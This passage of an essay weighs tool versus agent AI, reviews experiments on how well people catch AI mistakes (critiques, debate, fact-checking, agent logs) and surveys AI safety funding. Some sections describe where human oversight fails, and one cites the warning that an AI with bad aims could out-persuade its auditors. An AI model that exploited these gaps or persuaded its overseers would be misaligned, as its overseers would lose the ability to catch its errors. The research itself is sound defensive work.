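Some people hoped to avoid the problem by building only tools. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to a person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Branwen argues that this arrangement will not last.

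Gwern Branwen makes an economic argument that people slow machines down. Suppose a computer and a person each take half the time needed to make a decision. If engineers make the computer 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.005)), because the person takes as long as before. If the owner removes the person, the process becomes 200 times as fast. The faster the machine, the more its owner gains by removing the person, even if the machine is worse in some other respects.

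People may also stop adding anything useful. Chess players began to compete in teams with computers in the late 1990s, much as Vinge had suggested. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, they mostly selected from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided many games. Eventually, people contributed mainly by preparing openings in advance. They had clearly improved the computer's play for about ten years, less than the fifteen Licklider had hoped for.

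Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and these choices help it learn. It can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, as long as it can learn when acting does not help. Ivan Sutherland predicted in 1965 that machines able to prove theorems on their own would make tools for mathematicians useless, and Branwen extends the prediction to almost everything.

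The argument that an agent can do whatever a tool can do shows that the agent will be at least as capable, but not that people will find it as easy to understand or stop. Language models also gained much of their ability by learning to predict text that people had written, which involves no action in the world. But Branwen noticed that even this training had taught GPT-3, an early language model, to imitate agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adds that companies now deliberately make their models act as agents because customers want agents.

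### The claim that full automation is inevitable

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, go further than Branwen. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. They consider the choice between agents and tools that assist people a false one, because agents will be so much more useful that somebody will build them.

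They offer two kinds of historical evidence. The first is that inventors often make the same discovery independently once the necessary knowledge exists. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The second is that societies without contact have developed similar technologies. The founders note that both the Spanish and the Aztecs had irrigation, cotton weaving and the number zero.

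Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restricted some technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning. But they argue that countries without nuclear power could burn coal, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI, because nothing else could do the same job and many countries built them despite international pressure.

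To explain why agents resemble nuclear weapons in this respect, they compare two ways to clean rooms. A vacuum helps a person clean faster, but someone still has to be in every room. A company with robots that need no supervision can clean a thousand rooms at once without employing anyone. They expect AI to assist workers in almost every job while its abilities are limited, and then to replace them.

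The company has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion. Dyos, in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025), reported on the hostile reaction to its launch. The founders' essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago asks why they need to recruit people for something inevitable. Their answer is that they want it to happen sooner. The title of Drago's reply comes from his comparison of their view to John Calvin's doctrine of predestination. Drago has a commercial interest too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is trying to build AI to help individuals compete with automation.

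### How much does autonomy add?

The strongest reply to Branwen and Mechanize on this point is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and expect people to remain in control. Like Branwen, they think that requiring a person to approve every decision will fail, because the person will either approve everything without looking or lose out to a faster competitor. But they disagree that people must therefore give up oversight. People can audit a system before using it, limit what it can access, make its actions reversible, and have it refer uncertain cases to them.

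In the earlier example, if a person checks a random 5 per cent of decisions, the process becomes about 33 times as fast as it was originally (1/(0.005 + 0.025)). It would be about twice as fast if the person checked every decision, and 200 times as fast with no checks. Checking only a sample is safe only if an undetected mistake does limited damage, because most decisions go unchecked.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people who use AI, except in the few tasks where speed is decisive. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting political events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

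Both predictions now look less secure. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) describes a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals had been well ahead in spring 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor should expect a tie if people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, so the next few contests will be a better test. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating costs people money, but they often do it willingly, so this is weaker evidence about persuading them to harm themselves.

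Drago accepts that agents may eventually outperform assistants at some tasks. He hopes that assistants can compete by learning what an individual user knows and values, and that they will improve quickly because they have so many users. In 2025 he could fairly say that assistants were more useful than the unreliable agents of the day. By late 2026 agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his argument now depends much more on what assistants might become.

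### How strong is competition?

Drago's best example of successful steering is renewable energy. Coal and oil were cheaper for a long time, but governments subsidised wind and solar power until manufacturers had enough experience to compete. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe a similar process in their model. Drago also cites the Apollo programme, in which the United States government paid for technology that had no market demand.

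Barnett and colleagues could reply that a customer gets the same electricity from a solar panel as from a coal-fired power station, whereas an assistant still needs a person's time. The difference in spillover matters more for steering. Progress in solar panels did little to make coal cheaper, but progress in assistants often makes agents better, because companies can build both from the same model.

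Drago is more convincing when he criticises the claim of inevitability itself. Mechanize's founders say that people cannot forgo a technology that quickly offers an overwhelming advantage. If people do forgo one, the founders can always conclude that its advantage was too small or came too slowly. Drago also notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. This shows that people can leave a useful invention undeveloped, although the Aztecs had no competitors with carts.

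Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators have often stopped companies from competing by neglecting safety, including in mining, meatpacking and aviation. They also compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, but it is plausible that safety affected how they fared, because crashes are easy to see and to blame on a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media companies faced much less pressure, since researchers still disagree about how much harm their algorithms do.

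The self-driving example is better evidence for safety technologies than for substitutes. Waymo succeeded by making an autonomous car safer, and its cars have no driver to augment. Its success suggests that buyers and regulators may reward oversight of AI agents even where they don't want to keep people doing the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Competition is probably strongest there, because governments afraid of losing a war have less reason to slow down than companies worried about lawsuits. Branwen gives the example of American drones. The Air Force has struggled to recruit operators fast enough, and he thinks the pressure of operations is gradually turning their control into a formality.

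### Does delay have value?

Mechanize's founders concede that people can delay a technology, which is all that differential technology development requires. They object that delay would be harmful, because automation could produce enormous wealth and medical cures for people alive now. But earlier in 2025 one of them, Matthew Barnett, had put the chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years at about one in three. Drago quotes this estimate and argues that people should develop alternatives while they still have economic power. The founders expect governments to share the wealth, which would require institutions ready to do it.

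Their own evidence suggests that any one inventor can change the timing only slightly. They report that Hans von Ohain first ran his jet engine in March 1937 and Frank Whittle ran his in April, so if von Ohain had given up, the world would have had a working jet engine about a month later. A funder may gain equally little by paying for something others are about to invent, but can gain much more where few others are trying, as ARPA did when it connected different kinds of computers.

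*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a way to judge how long to delay superintelligent AI. Building it carries a one-time risk, which safety research can reduce beforehand. Waiting carries other risks, such as another dangerous technology arriving first. Another year of delay is worthwhile as long as that year's research reduces the risk from AI by more than the year adds in other risks. Safety research probably has diminishing returns, so a short delay can be valuable even if a very long one would be a mistake.

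Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters less when AI becomes capable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates their thesis, argues that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene after AI becomes capable. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay gradual. The objection is strongest for an AI that its developer uses internally to do research, because such an AI could have large effects before the public or any regulator has seen it.

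The value of a short delay also depends on what people do with it. Licklider's symbiosis needed a lead of years to be useful, but an oversight tool can be useful with a much shorter one. If the tool reveals a dangerous fault a month before a company deploys an agent, the company still has time to fix the fault or cancel the release.

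## Do AI tools improve human oversight? Experiments up to 2026

An oversight tool is worth developing sooner only if people catch more of an AI's mistakes with it than without it. Engelbart never ran that kind of test on NLS. Researchers have now run many on AI tools, and some of the tools help, so there is something worth funding. The gains are modest, though, and depend on details such as whether the tool shows people evidence or a verdict. Many published results also look more encouraging than they are, because the experimenters measured whether people did a task better with AI, not whether they noticed when the AI was wrong.

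### How a better score can hide worse checking

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The person gets 60 right and the AI gets 85. A second, equally able person then answers the questions while seeing the AI's answers, accepts nearly all of them, and gets 82 right.

| | Right where the AI is right (85 questions) | Right where the AI is wrong (15 questions) | Total right |
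| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| AI alone | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Person with AI | 81 | 1 | 82 |

With the AI's help, the person gets 22 more questions right, which Licklider and Engelbart would have counted as a success. But the pair does slightly worse than the AI alone, so an employer who wanted only right answers would do better without the person. The person is also nearly useless as a check on the AI, correcting only one of its 15 mistakes. Someone who hadn't seen the AI's answers would have got nine of those 15 questions right.

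Oversight depends on that middle column. It has to be judged by both caught mistakes and false alarms, because a person who rejected every answer would catch all 15 mistakes but also throw out 85 good answers. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much damage a missed mistake would do.

### The average of several hundred experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower,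 on average, than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

That average combines two opposite effects. When people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54. One team found both patterns using the same interface and participant pool. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. If so, people will become less useful as overseers when AI overtakes them, even if their own skills stay the same.

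Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for and read studies of generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The agents extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers, and the pattern had barely changed. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but scored 0.35 lower than the better of the two working alone. Only 171 of the effects, about 9 per cent, came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, so most researchers still do not find out whether the person adds anything.

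People gained more when they and the AI did different parts of a task. They also gained more when the AI explained its answers, although explanations had made no difference in the 2024 analysis. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, so they are better used to suggest new trials than to set rules for designers. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

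Neither analysis counts how often people caught the AI's mistakes. Some smaller experiments come closer to doing so.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI can help a reviewer by listing the faults in another AI's work. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compares its reviews of programs with deliberately inserted bugs to those of the contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for the company. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs, even though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. The contractors knew the programming language but sometimes lacked knowledge of the subject, so the result is weaker evidence about how CriticGPT compares with experts.

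The contractors made more comments when they had AI help. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that people working with CriticGPT did not do better overall than CriticGPT alone.

Peer review of scientific papers is a more realistic test, because nobody planted the faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They credited the AI with some major criticisms that every human reviewer had missed. One scientist found the AI reviews very good on technical matters, but thought some of the human reviewers' points could only have come from years of experience.

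The AI conference AAAI tried AI reviews on a larger scale for its 2026 meeting. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), people valued the reviews for being thorough but complained about nitpicking, factual errors and misreadings. These complaints matter for oversight because a reviewer has to spend time on every false criticism.

An AI critique can also make reviewers' judgments too similar. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers, working separately, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, this could easily be chance. If the effect is real, it is a serious drawback, because four independent reviewers have four chances to notice a hidden fault, while four who start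 from the same critique may have little more than one.

*ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual interface for examining large numbers of AI-written explanations and the automatic scores meant to measure their quality. In a controlled study, people found more faulty explanations with it than with a baseline tool, even in a short, timed task. The number of faulty explanations found is the right thing to measure, and people using the tool made the judgements themselves.

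### Debate before a human judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Supporters hope exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical. Participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either debating AIs or a single AI adviser over three rounds and judged the claim again. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 sessions with a single adviser.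 People with mainstream views were the most likely to be misled by the single adviser, abandoning a right answer in 22.9 per cent of sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger study on less familiar topics, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while it was about 50 per cent with a single adviser.

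The improvement was statistically significant, but 57.6 per cent is not much above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. The percentages imply that 92 people took part in that part of the study, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so their true accuracy may have been no better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

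Comparing debate with consultancy also makes debate look good, because the consultant is wrong half the time and few people would use such an adviser. An AI that is usually right is a more realistic danger. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the AI's answer was right on three of the four, and told participants that it was right most of the time. People scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to the AI, which scored 75 per cent by itself.

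Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate. They did no better overall, but did better on the questions the AI had got wrong.

The AI was wrong once for each of the 192 participants. Of these, 72 ended with the right answer, compared with about 96 expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Only 40 of the 72, about a fifth of all participants, had got the AI to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Much as in the made-up example of the 100 questions, people improved at the task but did worse than chance where the AI was wrong. In a second experiment, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

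Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023, and a better AI would make fewer mistakes. It would probably also defend the remaining ones better.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would make debate much cheaper, but the evidence for it is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises 2025 results from Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

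### Evidence instead of verdicts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results by changing which answers people checked and what they saw while checking. The participants judged whether sentences written by Google's AI, Gemini, were accurate. On 1,918 sentences, people recruited online were right 75.1 per cent of the time and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time.

The AI fact-checker assessed each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of usable assessments that agreed. They accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of those sentences, while a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3 per cent. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

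The researchers then gave each group of people a different kind of help with the uncertain sentences. The table shows individual accuracy for three of the groups.

| What people saw | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where the AI's verdict was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

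Search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but did harm when it was wrong. A one-round debate made no measurable difference in either case. With quotations and majority voting, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3 per cent.

This is good evidence that people and AI can check facts better together than either can alone. The combination made about 167 mistakes, compared with about 236 for the AI alone. But the same figures imply that about 125 of the 167 were in sentences the AI was confident about. No person checked those sentences under this scheme, so better help for the human checkers could not have caught these mistakes. Having people also check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts would catch some of them and show how common they were.

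The benefit also faded. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, individuals working without help were right 82.7 per cent of the time. Quotations no longer made them more accurate, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. A funder would therefore have to keep testing a tool after people had started using it.

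### Checking the work of agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to produce one answer, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and keeps a record of its steps for the user to read.

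In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the child price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39 per cent of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent when they saw a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. Participants' comments help explain the difference in results. They often accepted a wrong result because the agent's process looked reasonable.

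For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record, linked each item to the relevant step, and compared this interface with the original. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong results with either interface, and that the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. The new interface cut the average time to catch an error from 271 seconds to 230. But when people missed an error, they were more confident that the result was correct with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the original (3.6).

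With 24 wrong results per interface, the study could have missed a useful improvement. A trial would need about 140 wrong results per interface to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 54 to 70 per cent in the share of errors caught (7.84 × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.70 × 0.30)/0.16²), and somewhat more if each person judged several. Such a trial would still be small compared with the debate studies.

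At work, people also decide for themselves how much to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used coding agents. The developers set limits before an agent started, such as listing files it must not delete. They planned the work with it, often breaking a large job into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it ran. In the interviews, they talked most about reviewing the finished code.

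Developers found the agents' code hard to review because they had not written it and there was so much of it. An agent fixing one problem might change something else, so they had to reread everything after each fix. Many took shortcuts. Some assumed that if the agent's plan was good, the agent had followed it, and others treated passing the tests as proof that the code was correct. How carefully they checked depended on the job. One approved every line of code that other people's work would rely on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

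Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and nobody measured how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and agents now complete much longer tasks. This probably makes small, separately tested pieces less common and a full review less practical.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Overseers who have to approve one step after another stop reading the steps, and they gradually lose the skill to spot errors in work they no longer do themselves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill as an irony of automation, because operators get the least practice on the most reliable systems and are then least prepared when one fails. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make people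 stop and think at important points, and employers to rotate overseers, keep their skills in use and train them to recognise fatigue.

They draw partly on older research into automation and partly on early studies of AI, including the developer interviews, which share an author with their paper. The fact-checking results suggest that the decline is avoidable. Jain and colleagues' participants got better with practice, probably because they were still checking facts themselves. Overseers who only click "approve" get no such practice, so employers may need to keep giving them some of the work to do unaided, even when an agent could do it faster.

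### Advice that misleads

A tool that explains things well may also be good at persuading people of falsehoods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

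Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with bad aims could use this ability on the people who audit it. Their participants were giving opinions on policy, not looking for errors, so the experiments do not show how easily an auditor would be persuaded. The results still suggest limiting how much an AI adviser can write. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to 100 words a turn, though mainly to hold their participants' attention. A word limit can also make it harder to explain the truth, since a true explanation sometimes needs more words than a false one.

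### How long people will have something to add

Forecasting is a useful case because nobody can look up the answer in advance. In the summer of 2026, teams of professional and AI forecasters tied, finishing only 0.26 points per question apart (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. ForecastBench, which uses different questions to compare AI with people chosen for their exceptional forecasting records, also points to rough equality.

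Equal accuracy does not make people redundant. If a person and an AI have errors of the same average size, averaging their forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by

(1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.5, the error falls by a quarter. When ρ is 0.9, it falls by only 5 per cent. People are therefore most useful when they make different mistakes from the AI, and reading its answer first tends to make their mistakes the same. This is a reason to collect a person's judgement before showing them the AI's, although doing so takes more of their time.

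The human share of longer work could shrink quickly. Suppose that AI agents complete 25 per cent of a company's longer research tasks without help, and 50 per cent seven months later. Their odds of success have then tripled, from 1 to 3 to even.

If the odds of success keep tripling every seven months, the agents will complete 75 per cent of such tasks after another seven months and 90 per cent after fourteen. Real progress may be slower, and researchers may give better agents harder tasks. But at that tripling rate, the period in which people and computers do better together, which Licklider thought might last fifteen years, would be mostly over in less than two years.

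People will still need to check AI agents' work after they no longer need to do that work themselves, and checking may get harder as the agents' success rates rise. A researcher who accepts everything from an agent that is wrong half the time soon learns to check, but when only one result in ten is wrong, accepting them all unread will seem sensible on most days.

Oversight experiments will also get harder, because each one depends on somebody knowing which of the AI's answers were wrong. For short research tasks, experts can still identify the errors, or plant them as in the CriticGPT test. Once AI does work that no available expert can grade, researchers will struggle to tell whether a tool is improving people's judgement or only their confidence. Large trials of oversight tools are therefore more valuable now than they will be in a few years.

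## What funders are trying and how much leverage they have, 2025 and 2026

Governments and philanthropies have committed more money to AI safety in 2026 than in any previous year, but little of it clearly goes to helping people catch an AI's mistakes. Much of it pays for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The sums are also small compared with what companies spend on AI. In 1965, ARPA's computing office was the largest funder of its field with $15 million, but companies now fund and direct the field in which safety funders work. These funders have the most influence over work that companies have little reason to do themselves.

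### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports that the company contributed $7.5 million, or £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

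The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose among more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff scored each application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Sixty projects, about one application in 13, won grants averaging roughly £450,000. Licklider also helped researchers with their proposals, but he had no outside reviewers to catch his mistakes.

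The institute highlights three projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A group of economists is studying how to influence an AI's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

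Only LawZero's project is clearly meant to help people inspect an AI's work. The Stanford researchers will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers of autonomous agents could use it too, and this kind of spillover can cancel out a grant's safety benefits.

The first grants are too recent to have produced much. The UK AI Security Institute said in February that it would open a second round that summer, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Licklider made three-year commitments to spare laboratories this kind of uncertainty about their next funding.

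### ARIA changes its mind

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modelled partly on DARPA, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely. People first write a model of the system's surroundings and a specification of what counts as safe. An AI then supplies a proof that its actions meet the specification, and a simple program checks the proof. People no longer have to review every action, but they still have to get the model and the specification right, because a valid proof about the wrong specification doesn't show that the system is safe.

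ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning this would need. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals. Shortly before the deadline, the programme's leaders realised they would probably choose none of them. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explains that the last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly that staff expected many of the capabilities to "come online soon by default". They stopped the process after the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

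This was probably the right decision, since companies were about to build the same capabilities anyway and £18 million was almost a third of the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says the agency moved the money to other parts of the programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the programme now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical computer systems and infrastructure. ARIA is therefore relying on progress in autonomous agents to make its safety tools work, and would lose something if that progress slowed.

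A second ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents deal with one another securely on people's behalf. It awards grants every quarter and makes the results open-source by default, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page. One team is studying models that produce a checkable proof with each answer, which would help overseers. But secure ways for agents to negotiate and trade would also make it easier to let them work unsupervised. A funder who wanted to support only oversight would find this programme as hard to classify as the 1961 study group's research on pattern perception and problem solving.

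### DARPA and simulated people

DARPA is looking for a cheaper way to test teams of people and AI. Its *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* describes a programme in which researchers use generative AI to simulate many kinds of human teammate, then pair them with AI systems on tasks like those the military performs. The researchers measure how often each pair completes the task, compared with a baseline, and how well the AI adapts to its partner.

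Researchers could use simulated people to try thousands of designs before paying for a trial with real people. But a simulated tired officer is useful only if it misses the same errors a real one would, and checking that takes experiments with real officers. Task completion also does not measure how many of the AI's mistakes people catch.

DARPA and the National Science Foundation have also started AI Forge, a programme on making AI understandable, controllable and hard to attack. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* says the agencies had drawn up fifteen research challenges and were asking universities and companies for comments until 22 June 2026. One aim is to keep operators in control of AI systems as they become more complex, which is closer to oversight than anything in Strategic Computing.

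### Coefficient Giving

The largest sums come from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

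Three grants account for much of this money:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, whose researchers will use AI to help develop and test theories of alignment
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade their overseers
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress

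A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that its grant took six weeks, and that $52 million of it depends on its hiring progress and computing needs. IPTO worked at a similar speed, with a similarly short chain of approval. Speed helps a funder that expects powerful AI within a few years, but it also leaves a few people to decide where most of the money goes.

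Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time. It encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for computing and salaries. It also hopes to persuade staff at leading AI companies to leave and start safety projects. Their departures could also slightly slow the development of autonomous AI.

AI will help Resolution's researchers search for proofs, in the kind of partnership Licklider described. But the grant is meant to make AI behave well, rather than to help ordinary users notice when it doesn't. Coefficient Giving's totals also don't separate oversight tools from the rest of its safety funding.

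### Tools for human reasoning

The funders closest to Licklider and Engelbart in spirit are much smaller. The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start organisations meant to make advanced AI go well, ran a twelve-week fellowship in 2025 for people building AI tools for human reasoning. The Cosmos Institute, which supports work on AI and human autonomy, worked with a free-speech organisation that year to offer $1 million in grants for AI that helps people seek the truth. The $1 million is less than 1 per cent of Resolution's grant.

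Some researchers who study threats to humanity's survival want funders to do far more to speed up the development of AI tools for forecasting, checking facts, negotiating and verifying agreements, and dealing with particular dangers such as pandemics or misaligned AI. A funder can do this without training its own model. It can collect the data a tool will need, build the interface and recruit users in advance, so that the tool is ready as soon as general models are good enough. It can also persuade whoever controls large amounts of computing power to use it early for safety research.

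One funder can carry out this plan without anyone else's agreement, which gives it a practical advantage over slowing dangerous technology. Critics reply that politicians and businesses will pay for better forecasts and negotiating tools anyway, so philanthropists should concentrate on automating safety research. Supporters answer that companies may build these tools too late to help. AI had roughly matched professional forecasters by 2026, which gives the critics some support on forecasting. Negotiation tools raise a separate problem, since a small group could use them to gain power over everyone else.

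In *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to a collection of project proposals, the Washington think tank IFP, short for the Institute for Progress, argues that the order in which AI capabilities arrive depends partly on choices people can still make. For example, AI improves quickly where there is plenty of data, so a government that releases scientific data can bring useful applications forward. The essay offers four principles:

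- Use AI first where it is already strong, and watch for dangerous abilities early enough to prepare defences.
- Count the cost of delaying useful technology, such as new vaccines, as well as the risks of developing it.
- Change how governments fund science, with faster grants and more support for large teams.
- Accept that forecasts will often be wrong, and pay for better measurement.

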